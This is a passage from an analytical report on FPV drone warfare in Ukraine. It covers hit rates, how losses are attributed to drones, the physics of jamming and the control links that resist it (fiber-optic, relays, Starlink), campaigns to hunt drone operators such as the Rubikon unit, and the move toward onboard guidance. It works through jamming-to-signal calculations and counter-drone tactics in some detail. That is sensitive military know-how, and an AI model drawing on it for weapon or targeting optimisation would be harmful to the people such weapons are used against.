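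The rates differ partly because the sources count different things as attempts. Jajcay's 43 percent covers only flights that took place. When he includes requests that the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference, his rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent. A pilot might reasonably quote the higher rate, but the lower one is more useful to a commander who needs a target hit soon.

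The sources also differ on what counts as success. In the 2026 model, FPV drones have a 72 percent chance of hitting a standard armored vehicle that has no jammers or other drone defenses, but only a 50 percent chance of disabling it. Against modified vehicles with jamming and guns in support, the chance of disabling one falls to about 19 percent. These inputs are the author's estimates, and the 19 percent figure may be too high. It would mean about five drones per disabled vehicle, while the special operators reported 10 to 15. Soldiers in the open are much easier to hurt, so with the same drones and pilots, a unit that mostly attacks infantry will report better results than one that attacks armor.

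The official Ukrainian figure of 39 per 100 is not strictly a hit rate, because it covers every kind of strike drone, including large bombers that can drop several munitions in one flight and return. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* describes the same 76,859 targets as "destroyed or damaged," a looser standard than disabling a vehicle. In January 2026, the drone branch used 37,054 FPV drones and hit an average of 896 targets a day, or 75 targets for every 100 FPV drones. Those targets include ones hit by bombers and interceptor drones, so the higher ratio doesn't show that accuracy had doubled since the summer.

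A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a little under half of the FPV drones launched under human control in 2024 and 2025 hit their targets. Against heavily protected vehicles, perhaps one in ten or fewer had the intended effect. The 2026 estimates do not show a clear improvement, and no one has published a large record from that year that counts misses as carefully as hits.

### The share of losses attributed to drones

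Drones can cause most of the losses in a war even if most of them miss. Kostiuk and colleagues write that drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to over 70 to 80 percent by 2025, though their source is an interview with a single platoon commander. Molloy attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses to drones.

Ukrainian officials have since given higher figures. Drones accounted for about 90 percent of strikes on enemy targets in the summer of 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). In September Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defense minister, put the share at 95 percent, Thomas reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

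These percentages do not form a single series because they variously measure casualties, equipment losses and strikes. The ministry's count comes from DELTA and includes hits on shelters and enemy drones shot down, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). Fedorov reported 819,737 successful strikes for 2025, all confirmed by video, and Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* gives a partial breakdown. About 29,000 of the strikes, or about one in 28, knocked out or badly damaged heavy weapons such as tanks and artillery. Another 62,000 hit lighter equipment such as cars and ammunition stores, and 32,000 brought down Russian drones.

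Video confirmation makes strikes harder to invent, but it probably makes drones look more effective relative to mines and shells, which often destroy targets when no one is filming.

Hospital records would avoid this bias, but few are public. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cites a report from the summer of 2025 by Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist. He reported that FPV attacks along highways caused 70 percent of the injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians in data from an unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk. The data don't depend on the army's strike counts, but they cover only one facility, in a sector where Russian drones were targeting vehicles on the supply roads.

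Even analysts who count honestly have to choose which weapon to credit when several hit the same vehicle. Suppose mines stop 60 of 100 vehicles and drones then burn all 100. Drones get credit for 100 vehicles if analysts credit the last weapon to hit, but only 40 if they credit the first. Neither number measures how many vehicles would have escaped without the drones, or without the mines.

The vast majority of flights by Jajcay's team were against targets already hit by another weapon, usually a mortar shell or a munition dropped by a reusable drone. Fewer than one mission in ten made a precision strike that only an FPV drone could have made. He doesn't remember any target that was out of range of mortars, whose shells cost less than $100 each, while an FPV flight cost about $500. His experience supports Bronk's argument that drones depend heavily on the mines and guns used alongside them.

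This objection lowers the FPV drone's share of the credit more than the share of drones as a whole, because when a reusable drone drops the first munition and an FPV drone follows, both strikes belong to drones. The second strike can also matter, since an army can tow away and repair a vehicle that has only hit a mine, but not one that has burned out. Drones find most of the targets, so many of the kills credited to artillery depend on them as well. Jajcay himself accepts, in an article for the think tank CEPA, that mortars have trouble hitting moving vehicles and targets inside bunkers, against which an FPV drone can be devastating.

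Drones very probably deliver most of the final blows in Ukraine. It's unclear from one team's missions how many they would still deliver without mines and artillery, since Jajcay thinks his commanders often used FPV drones simply because they had them.

### What mass production does to a low hit rate

Ukrainian companies made over two million FPV drones in 2024, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Molloy puts the figure for 2025 at 4.5 million and says Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month that year. In March 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said Russia could now make more than 19,000 FPV drones a day, according to Pohorilov in *Ukrainian drones hit over 105,000 Russian assets in February* (2026). At that rate, Russia would make about seven million in a year.

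At these volumes, even a poor hit rate produces many hits. If one in five of 4.5 million drones succeeds, that makes 900,000 hits. By Molloy's figures, Fedorov's 819,737 strikes come to 18 for every 100 FPV drones Ukraine built in 2025, or at most 34 for every 100 drones its forces used. This is only a rough check, because bombers made some of the strikes and some of the drones never flew, but it fits the published hit rates fairly well. Ukraine built about 150 FPV drones for every heavy weapon that its drones of all types knocked out or badly damaged.

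Sending more drones at a single target helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each drone has an independent 20 percent chance of hitting, ten drones have an 89 percent chance of at least one hit. If a jammer covers the target, all ten may fail. The crew then has to wait, attack from elsewhere or use a different type of drone.

A low hit rate also uses up pilots' time, which can't be replaced by making more drones. In good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from the request to the strike. At one hit in five, a crew flying one drone after another would need an hour and a quarter on average to hit its target, and by then a truck would be gone. Several crews could attack it at once if there were enough pilots and free radio frequencies.

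The 2026 model estimates that a brigade would need about 3,200 FPV drones to disable 450 armored vehicles of a well-defended enemy, assuming a hit rate somewhat worse than average. The same task would take about 1,020 loitering munitions, the more expensive and reliable attack drones that Western arms companies make. At the rate Molloy gives for 2025, Ukraine built 3,200 FPV drones in a little over six hours. An army with secure supply roads and plenty of pilots might well choose FPV drones, but marines on a remote island would have to carry three times as many of them as loitering munitions and find the people to fly them.

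## Jamming and the control links that resist it

Enemy jamming caused 31 of every 100 flights by Jajcay's team to fail, more than all other causes combined. Both armies have since turned to control links that an ordinary jammer can't cut, and some people now conclude that jamming no longer matters. The physics of radio explains why jamming worked so well against small drones and what drawbacks each way around it has.

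### The signals a drone depends on

A radio-controlled FPV drone needs a control link to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and a video link to carry the camera's picture back. The drone stops responding if noise drowns out the control link. If only the video is lost, the pilot can still steer the drone but can't see where it is going. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, points out that losing the control link is most serious for drones with little autonomy, and a basic FPV drone has almost none.

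A Shahed flying a preset route needs no pilot, but it depends on signals from navigation satellites to calculate its position. If a jammer drowns out those signals, the drone must rely on its motion sensors, whose errors build up over time. In spoofing, a transmitter on the ground imitates the satellites' signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and the drone flies off course with no sign of a fault.

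Ukraine's army used to disrupt the navigation of Russian drones so that they missed their targets, according to The Counteroffensive's *How Elon's satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster*. Russia responded, probably from June 2025, by fitting Shaheds with antennas that can tune out signals from a jammer's direction, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

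### Why the link fails near the target

The control link survives if the pilot's signal is strong enough, relative to the jamming, when both reach the drone. In free space, where nothing blocks or reflects the waves, radio power falls with the square of the distance. The jamming-to-signal ratio is therefore

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

Here P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. The formula assumes that the antennas are similar and that the jammer puts all its power on the pilot's frequency. *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024) gives the ratio in decibels and adds a random term for terrain, obstacles and weather.

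Suppose a truck carries a jammer exactly as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. The pilot sits 10 kilometers away and flies the drone straight at the truck.

| Drone to truck | Drone to pilot | Jamming-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 9 km | 1 km | 0.01 |
| 5 km | 5 km | 1 |
| 2 km | 8 km | 16 |
| 1 km | 9 km | 81 |
| 0.1 km | 9.9 km | 9,801 |

If the link can withstand jamming ten times as strong as the signal, it fails 2.4 kilometers from the truck. If the pilot's transmitter is made a hundred times more powerful, the link still fails about 300 meters out. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone then flies for 11 seconds with nobody steering, which is long enough for a moving truck to get out of the way. Real terrain usually makes things worse for the pilot, since hills and trees block the distant signal before they block the nearby jammer. Onboard guidance is meant to steer the drone after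 the link fails.

The video link is harder to jam from the truck because the receiver is with the pilot. By the time the drone arrives, it and the jammer are about equally far from the pilot, so the jammer gains nothing from distance and must be more powerful than the drone's transmitter. Distance gives a jammer a large advantage against satellite navigation. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, so a jammer 10 kilometers from the drone is 2,000 times closer. With equal transmitter power, its signal would reach the drone four million times stronger than the satellite's.

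### Changing frequencies and relaying the signal

The simplest response to jamming is to move to a frequency that the enemy isn't jamming. *UAV Traffic Management* describes three types of jamming. A spot jammer broadcasts noise on one frequency, so it can't affect a drone that switches to another. Barrage jamming covers a wide band but needs immense power to work across all of it. A sweeping jammer jumps between frequencies, which takes much less power but lets some data through.

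In the example, a jammer that had to spread its power evenly over 25 channels would break the link at about 600 meters instead of 2.4 kilometers. But the enemy can look for the new frequency and add jammers to cover it, and friendly crews also need room in the same spectrum. Jammers can also improve without more power. In an experiment by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec, cited in the survey, a jammer that exploited the structure of the control signal disrupted the link at lower jamming-to-signal ratios than a sweeping jammer needed.

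A relay drone shortens the last leg of the signal's path to the attacking drone. The relay must stay far enough from the jammer to receive the pilot's commands. At 2.5 kilometers from the truck, it can just barely receive them, and the attacking drone keeps its link until it is about 600 meters from the truck. A relay in the air can also send signals over hills that would block a transmitter on the ground. But the relay is another aircraft to buy and fly, and if the enemy shoots it down, every drone that depends on it loses its link.

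Russia has spread this risk by fitting Shaheds with modems that form a mesh network, so a drone that loses its own connection to the operator can still receive commands relayed by its neighbors. Beskrestnov said Shaheds of this kind carried out the attack on February 1, 2026, that hit a bus carrying miners and killed at least 12 people. The Institute for the Study of War notes that the network needs many drones with modems in the air together, and that Russia doesn't fit the modems to every type. Russia also uses larger "mothership" drones to carry short-range FPV drones toward their targets, and Russian sources say some of these used Ukrainian SIM cards to connect to Ukraine's mobile network.

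### Fiber-optic cable

Russia first fielded fiber-optic FPV drones in the spring of 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. The cable is immune to radio jamming, gives the pilot a clear picture down to the ground, and emits no signal that would reveal the pilot's position. Because the link needs little power, a drone can land beside a road and wait. Russian crews around Kostiantynivka, in the Donetsk region, used such "sleeper" drones to ambush supply vehicles in early 2026.

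Most fiber-optic drone cables are 5 to 20 kilometers long, although developers have built prototypes that reach 50. By October 2025, Russian fiber-optic drones were hitting parts of Kramatorsk, more than 19 kilometers behind the front. One reached the outskirts of Kharkiv for the first time on February 25, 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 26, 2026* (2026).

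Longer range requires more fiber, which adds weight. Standard coated fiber weighs a little under 70 grams per kilometer, so 20 kilometers weighs about 1.3 kilograms without the spool, nearly as much as the whole explosive charge of a typical FPV drone. A crew can accept a smaller charge or use a bigger drone, which costs more. The extra weight also makes the drone slower and less agile, and the cable can still snag or snap. Ukrainian soldiers have stretched barbed wire across the ground and used motors to turn it, winding up the cables until they break. Nets and guns work against fiber-optic drones as they do against other drones.

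It's unclear what share of each army's FPV drones now use fiber, because neither side has given a count that can be checked, and published videos can't replace one. In February 2026, Russian units around Kostiantynivka were flying both fiber-optic and ordinary tactical FPV drones against supply routes. This is consistent with the cable's limits and suggests that fiber-optic drones have supplemented radio-controlled ones rather than replaced them. Fiber-optic drones have also spread beyond Ukraine. Hezbollah used them against Israeli troops in Lebanon in 2026.

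### Russia's Starlink drones

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, lets a pilot control a drone from hundreds of kilometers away. The drone's terminal resists jamming with an antenna that focuses on a narrow beam toward the satellite and picks up little from other directions. This makes up for the satellite being much farther from the drone than a jammer would be, which would otherwise make the link easy to drown out.

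Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence first warned of Russian drones with Starlink in early summer 2025, after examining the debris of a Shahed. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces began using Starlink regularly on Molniya drones, cheap aircraft made partly of plywood and foam, in November 2025, and on a large scale in January 2026. A Molniya normally reaches about 30 kilometers. Russian crews used Molniyas with Starlink to hunt trucks on the highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, in a campaign that reached up to 100 kilometers behind the front. On January 15 Beskrestnov recorded the first Starlink-equipped BM-35, a larger one-way attack drone, and put its range at up to 500 kilometers. Moving vehicles that far back had been fairly safe, because a drone flying to preset coordinates can't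 follow them.

Russia lost this advantage within weeks because of restrictions on Starlink access, not jamming. SpaceX restricted terminals in Ukraine on February 1 at Ukraine's request. The Ukrainian government then allowed only registered terminals to connect, and on February 5 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, said the Russian ones no longer worked. The system also cut off terminals moving faster than roughly 70 kilometers an hour unless they had a special military account, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

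A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia region reported fewer Russian assaults and FPV flights after the cutoff. Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, stopped giving locations for its strikes. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 percent less effective. The figure is rough and covers a short period, but a decline is plausible. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that in the south Russia was replacing some of the lost FPV strikes with glide bombs.

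Forecasts of how long Russia would need to recover vary widely. A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to spend about six months looking for an alternative, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expected no adequate replacement for three to five years. Both could be right, since mesh networks can restore some of the lost range long before Russia has its own satellite network.

Satellite links can also be jammed. In June 2026 Ukraine identified the Volna Kupol Garant, a Russian system that can suppress Starlink over 20 square kilometers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026). If that area is a circle, its radius is about 2.5 kilometers, enough to cover a depot or a radar site but not a long supply road. Reuters' *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones* (2026) describes these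 jammers as a response to Ukraine's "mid-strike" campaign against targets behind the Russian front.

### The speed cap on Ukraine's drones

Ukraine also depends on SpaceX. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone crews use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to fly interceptor drones and to strike targets up to about 200 kilometers behind the front. On the night of October 14, 2026, drones began to lose the connection at speeds that varied by unit from 72 to 161 kilometers an hour. Troops near Huliaipole canceled missions after losing the signal at speeds as low as 110 kilometers an hour, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). The next day the threshold rose to 160, which was still too low for interceptors chasing Russia's new jet-powered Shaheds.

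The measured effect on air defense was small. Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77 percent to about 74 percent between October 14 and 24, according to Institute for the Study of War figures in NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). That means about 26 of every 100 drones got through instead of 23, an increase of about an eighth. A three-point change is hard to attribute to the cap, because with 1,000 drones, chance alone could easily move the rate by two points, and weather or a change of targets could move it further.

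The rate also doesn't reflect the resources needed to sustain it. Ukraine used F-16 fighters as well, firing scarce, expensive air-to-air missiles or risking the aircraft in cannon attacks. A ten-day disruption doesn't show what would happen once the missiles ran low.

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said on October 24 that Starshield was back to its former speeds, but the speed cap returned in November. Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026) reports a limit of 161 kilometers an hour along the whole front and over occupied territory. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia was by then on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in a month, twelve times as many as in August. At that volume, a drop of three percentage points in the interception rate would let nearly 200 more drones through.

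The later speed cap may have hurt Ukraine's attacks more than the first hurt its defense. Two military sources cited in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) said that medium-range strike drones had suffered heavy losses and that commanders had canceled some missions. But Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the October changes had affected military operations only briefly. Strikes on refineries inside Russia were unaffected because Ukrainian forces can't use Starlink there.

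Reports differ on who imposed the cap. Militarnyi attributes the October restrictions to SpaceX acting at the White House's request, while The Telegraph reported that Musk had initiated them personally. Musk said he had restricted only civilian Starlink, and SpaceX told Kyiv that the November trouble was a technical issue, an explanation Zelensky did not believe. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that the question was still open on December 2. Relying on one supplier creates a single point of failure even without a political decision. A global Starlink outage once cut off frontline drone units for about two and a half hours, according to Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption*.

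### What jamming has achieved

Nobody has published comparable figures for losses to jamming in each year of the war. Jajcay's tally is the clearest measurement, but it covers only one team over six months, so it can't show whether jamming has become more or less effective since. Official totals don't help much either. Ukraine said its forces "shot down or suppressed" 112 of 140 Shahed-type drones on the night of October 26, 2026, but that count combines drones stopped by electronic warfare with those stopped by missiles, guns and interceptors.

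A loss rate would miss much of what jamming does. A crew that doesn't launch because a jammer is running loses no drone, but the target survives. An army that switches to fiber-optic control will lose fewer drones to jamming, but the fiber adds weight and reduces range and agility. A falling loss rate could therefore mean either that jamming had failed or that it had forced the enemy to use a more awkward weapon.

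Jamming helped protect supply lines in Ukraine, although nobody can separate its effect from that of guns and missiles. The Institute for the Study of War says that for about three years, air defenses and electronic warfare together kept the Russian and Ukrainian armies from systematically attacking supply lines well behind the front. Russia began such attacks in some places in 2025, with fiber-optic drones among its main weapons, and used Starlink to extend their reach to 100 kilometers in January 2026. After Russia lost Starlink, its drones became less effective at long range.

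Russian commanders evidently still take jamming seriously. Watling (2025) found in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Russian forces were systematically locating and striking Ukrainian electronic warfare positions, radars, command posts and drone pilots, using weapons that included fiber-optic FPV drones. The two types of drone work better together, because once a fiber-optic drone destroys a jammer, cheaper radio-controlled drones can follow.

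Jamming still matters because both armies still fly radio-controlled drones, which are vulnerable to it. Satellite links resist ordinary jammers, but purpose-built ones can disrupt them at close range. No radio jammer can stop a drone controlled through an intact cable.

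## Attacks on drone operators and their equipment

An army that can't jam a drone can still attack the people flying it and the antennas they depend on. When Robert Brovdi took command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in June 2025, he made enemy pilots their top priority. Under the points scheme that rewards units with equipment, units now earned 15 points for wounding a Russian pilot and 25 for killing one, as much as for six tanks, according to Censor.NET's *Eliminating enemy drone pilots to become priority for Unmanned Systems Forces*.

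### Why crews are worth more than drones

Shooting down an FPV drone prevents one attack, but its crew can soon launch another drone. Teams flying short-range drones often use 10 to 15 munitions a day, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*. At that rate, putting one crew out of action for a month prevents 300 to 450 attacks.

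Most crews are probably less productive than that. According to NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*, Brovdi said in May 2026 that the average Ukrainian strike crew had about three confirmed hits a month. Three hits from 300 drones would be a 1 percent hit rate, far below any published estimate, so either the average crew flies much less often or the figure leaves out many hits. Brovdi wants every crew to reach ten. If that is realistic, a good crew is worth several ordinary ones, and an enemy gains most by finding the good crews.

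Crews are also harder to replace than drones. Russia's drone forces grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 on May 1, by Brovdi's count (Kyiv Independent, 2026). Syrskyi reported in March that Russia was building 19,000 FPV drones a day. At that rate, it would have built over two million in those four months, or about 80 for each person it added. The number per new pilot would be higher, since many of the new people were presumably not pilots.

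### How armies find and strike crews

An FPV pilot has to stay in one place while flying, and crews of reconnaissance drones reveal their position through their radio signals. Watling found that their equipment can weigh up to 1.5 tonnes, so they can't leave quickly once the enemy locates them. Fiber-optic control removes the radio link to the drone, but Watling reports that armies can also detect and strike pilots who use it. These crews still have to reach their position, launch drones and receive supplies under enemy drone surveillance.

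By August 2025, Russian forces were using drones to find radars, jammers and these crews. They then attacked them with artillery, rockets, Molniya drones, fiber-optic FPV drones and glide bombs, which are aircraft bombs fitted with wings. When small groups of Russian infantry infiltrated, the Ukrainians sent reconnaissance drones to look for them, which gave the Russians more chances to find the drones' pilots. Watling says the Russians wanted to push Ukrainian crews away from the front to reduce their range and the number of drones watching Russian forces.

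Small drones usually can't carry a large enough charge to kill a dug-in drone crew. Ukrainian planners told Watling that they prefer to use laser-guided artillery shells against such crews, because a drone big enough to carry the charge costs more and is easier to shoot down. This supports Bronk's argument that drones work best alongside traditional firepower, since even fights between drone forces depend partly on artillery.

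Antennas are easier to destroy. Rubikon has become precise enough to hit individual antennas and Starlink terminals, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling*. These probably cost less than the drones that hit them, so the cost-exchange ratio looks poor if it counts only the equipment destroyed. But the strike is a much better trade if it also keeps a crew from flying for a day while it waits for a replacement.

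### Rubikon's record

Russia's defense minister, Andrei Belousov, set up the Rubikon center (also spelled Rubicon) in August 2024 to bring scattered drone projects under one organization. It develops and buys drones, trains operators and sends its own units to the front. In FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), Rob Lee, a former US Marine, and Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian marine, report that Rubikon grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 in 2026. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told KION that Rubikon was a leading problem for Ukrainian operators, partly because it trained other Russian units.

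In its first known campaign, Rubikon attacked supply lines in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine had seized territory in August 2024. In *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*, Lee told RFE/RL that these attacks were a key reason Russia recovered nearly all of the territory in February and March 2025. From February, Rubikon also systematically hunted Ukrainian drone operators. Each of its units specialized in one kind of target, such as FPV, reconnaissance or heavy bomber drones, and radio specialists helped locate the crews.

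Rubikon published footage of 31 strikes in January 2025 and 2,246 in November. It claimed to have beaten the November figure by over 40 percent in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026). The increase partly reflects the unit's growth, and perhaps a greater willingness to publish.

LostArmour, a tracking site run by pro-Russian volunteers, found that over 25 percent of Rubikon's strikes up to September 2025 hit drones, and another 15 percent hit radar, communications and electronic warfare equipment. The New York Times checked the site's entries and judged 97 percent of them accurate. That is good evidence that most of the recorded strikes happened, but it gives no information about failed attacks.

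Ukrainian testimony about Rubikon is useful because soldiers have little reason to praise an enemy unit. Kyrylo Veres, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, called Rubikon's pilots "the best" in July 2025. Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia’s Rubikon Center* reports that brigades near Kostiantynivka said infantry had to withdraw when Rubikon's strikes cut off supplies. Soldiers may still credit Rubikon with the work of other Russian units, or blame it for Ukraine's own shortages.

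Rapid growth has weakened Rubikon. The unit lowered its recruiting standards, and when its first commander left to lead a new drone brigade, about 600 specialists went too. Rubikon also took experienced crews from frontline brigades, which worsened those brigades' reconnaissance and fire support. Lee and Putiata say Ukraine once made the same mistake.

### Ukraine's campaign against Russian crews

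Russian war bloggers noticed Brovdi's new priority almost at once, reporting in June 2025 that Ukrainian drone crews were hunting Russian operators first and not sparing ammunition, according to Charter 97's *The Hunt Has Begun*. Mariia Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian center that supports aerial reconnaissance, called for going further and creating dedicated "anti-Rubicon" units. In 2026 Fedorov, then the defense minister, said Ukraine had begun creating units to hunt drone pilots, Ukrinform reports in *Special Operations Center 'Alpha' preemptively eliminate Russian drone operators*.

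Analysts disagree about whether Ukraine should copy Rubikon's organization. Bob Tollast, a RUSI researcher, argues in *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025) that Kyiv needs a centralized plan to match Rubikon. Leonid Sokolov counters in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization* (2026) that centralization lets Russia mobilize resources quickly but gives Ukraine critical points to strike.

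The largest test of these attacks so far came during Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's offensive around Lyman from late spring to fall 2026. The Third Army Corps mapped Russian command and communications posts before hitting them, according to *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots* (Zoria, 2026). Biletskyi, the corps's commander at the time, said it used drones without limit on every Rubikon position it found (Zoria, 2026, *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*). This may have been a good use of drones, because fifty used against one crew is fewer than a busy crew launches in a week.

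On September 18 the corps said Russia had pulled Rubikon, an elite drone unit, out of the sector in northern Donetsk Oblast after heavy losses (Farrell, 2026). The corps claimed to have destroyed the unit's control system, depots and launch sites and killed experienced operators, according to the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal (2026).

Outsiders confirm part of this. In *A Quiet Ukrainian Counteroffensive, A 'Rout' For Russian Forces* (Eckel, 2026), the analysts Konrad Muzyka and Dara Massicot say the offensive stopped a Russian attempt to encircle Sloviansk and Kramatorsk from the north. Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Operation Vivaldi’ pushed Russian forces back around Lyman in the Donbas* (2026) agrees that the Russian position had deteriorated, but found no confirmation of Ukraine's claim to have driven the Russians back across a river. These gains don't show how many Rubikon operators died, or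 whether those losses made the gains possible.

Rubikon was still operating in December 2026, when a Ukrainian air defense officer blamed its arrival near the border for a surge in FPV attacks on the city of Kharkiv (Kulish, 2026, *What’s it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit*). The officer thought its crews were training by hunting civilians.

### How many operators die

There are few figures for crew losses, and they vary widely. Lee told RFE/RL that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week because of Rubikon. The Unmanned Systems Forces have a cumulative casualty rate of 1 percent, according to DroneXL's (2026) summary of a profile of Brovdi in The Economist.

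Both figures could be accurate. The first describes one brigade in what was probably its worst week, and analysts repeat it because it is so extreme. The second covers a whole branch with some of Ukraine's best crews. If that figure includes headquarters and support staff, the loss rate among those working near the front must be higher. Neither figure gives a typical monthly loss rate for an ordinary brigade's drone crews, which is needed to judge whether an army is losing pilots faster than it trains them.

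Russian losses are also unclear. Ukraine said in November 2026 that it had struck four Russian drone control posts in one day, including one of Rubikon's, but was still assessing the casualties (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). Russia's drone forces have grown to 114,000, which suggests that losses have not stopped it from adding people, though the new crews may be less skilled than those killed.

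### What an army loses when its crews move back

Crews that survive by retreating become less useful. Suppose the front is a straight line, a drone has range R, and the crew launches from a distance d behind the line. The area of enemy ground within reach is

R² × arccos(d/R) − d × √(R² − d²)

with the angle in radians. A drone with a range of 15 kilometers, launched from 5 kilometers behind the front, can reach 10 kilometers beyond it and covers about 206 square kilometers of enemy ground. If the crew moves back to 12 kilometers, the drone reaches only 3 kilometers beyond the front and covers about 37 square kilometers. The crew has lost 70 percent of its reach but 82 percent of its area.

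Moving a reconnaissance drone's crew back 7 kilometers adds 14 kilometers to every round trip, so the drone can spend less time over the enemy on each battery. An army then needs more drones and crews to watch the same ground.

Watling says the pressure on pilots had already shortened their effective range by 2025. Most FPV kills took place within 3 kilometers in front of or behind Ukraine's forward positions, even though drones could fly much farther.

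The Institute for the Study of War judges that a Russian strike campaign in the summer and fall of 2025 likely enabled Russia to advance near Pokrovsk and later near Huliaipole. Russian forces struck drone operators' positions, supply roads, fortifications, and the heavy drones and ground robots that supplied isolated troops. These attacks opened gaps in Ukraine's positions and drone defenses, which small groups of infantry used to infiltrate. The institute doesn't separate the effect of hitting crews from that of cutting supplies, which also stops crews from flying once they run out of batteries.

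Hammes expected drones to favor defenders, who can stay still and hidden while attackers have to move. Drone crews are a partial exception because, even when they stay still, they reveal themselves by transmitting, launching and resupplying. An attacker can therefore wear them down before its troops advance. Russia did this around Pokrovsk, and Ukraine says it did the same around Lyman. In *Biletskyi details Vivaldi gains, signals more Ukrainian successes may follow* (NV, 2026), Biletskyi said his troops there had attacked with fewer drones and far less artillery than the Russians. If he is right, the number of drones on each side matters less than how many crews can still operate within range of the assault.

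### Shelters, distant pilots and autonomy

The simplest protection for a drone crew is to dig in. A covered position can stop a small drone's explosive charge, which forces the enemy to use guided shells or glide bombs, which are scarcer. The crew can also connect its antenna by a long cable, so that an attack on the source of the radio signal hits the antenna rather than the crew. But the crew still has to go outside to prepare drones and replace damaged antennas.

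A pilot can also fly a drone from far behind the front over a satellite or internet connection, while others launch it. But FPV pilots need a connection with very little delay, and satellite links create dependence on one supplier, as Ukraine experienced in 2026. Brovdi plans to move personnel farther from direct combat, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine’s Drone Commander Says Three Eliminated Russian Battalions a Day Is Not Enough*. Ukraine is also testing ways to launch drones without people nearby, though these are still far from routine use under fire. A photograph in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Hit 180,000 Targets in May* (2026) shows soldiers at a training ground flying a drone off a ground robot in April 2026.

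Fedorov has argued that artificial intelligence will gradually let Ukraine take operators off the front line, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone face Rubikon, Russia’s deadly new unit targeting drone operators*. Autonomy should help protect operators, because a crew that can launch a drone and leave is exposed for minutes instead of hours, and a drone that needs no control link doesn't reveal where its pilot is. Autonomy would also ease the shortage of trained pilots.

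Replacing drone pilots with software would still leave most of a unit's people in place. Militarnyi reports that a full-strength Rubikon detachment has 474 people and 54 strike crews, mostly of three or four people each. If software replaced one pilot in every crew, the detachment would shrink by 54 people, or about 11 percent. It would still need people to prepare and launch drones, scout, repair equipment and bring up supplies.

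Ukraine already attacks the bases and stores that supply Russian drone units. It burned a Rubikon logistics base near Mariupol in April 2026, Euromaidan Press reported, and in the fall it said it had destroyed one of the unit's drone stores, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Confirms Total Destruction of Russia’s Rubikon Drone Storage Near Volnovakha*. Launch distance limits the reach of autonomous drones as well as piloted ones. If attacks push launch teams back from 5 kilometers to 12, an autonomous drone loses 82 percent of the area it can reach, the same share as a piloted drone with the same range.

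## How jamming moves guidance onto the drone

Analysts usually trace the spread of autonomy among drones to jamming. Jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone. Links that resist jamming are limited or expensive, while a small computer that can steer the drone over its last stretch is cheap, so armies put guidance on board. The evidence for each step is fairly good, but together the steps explain only terminal guidance, in which a person still picks the target, and not full autonomy.

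### Testing the argument

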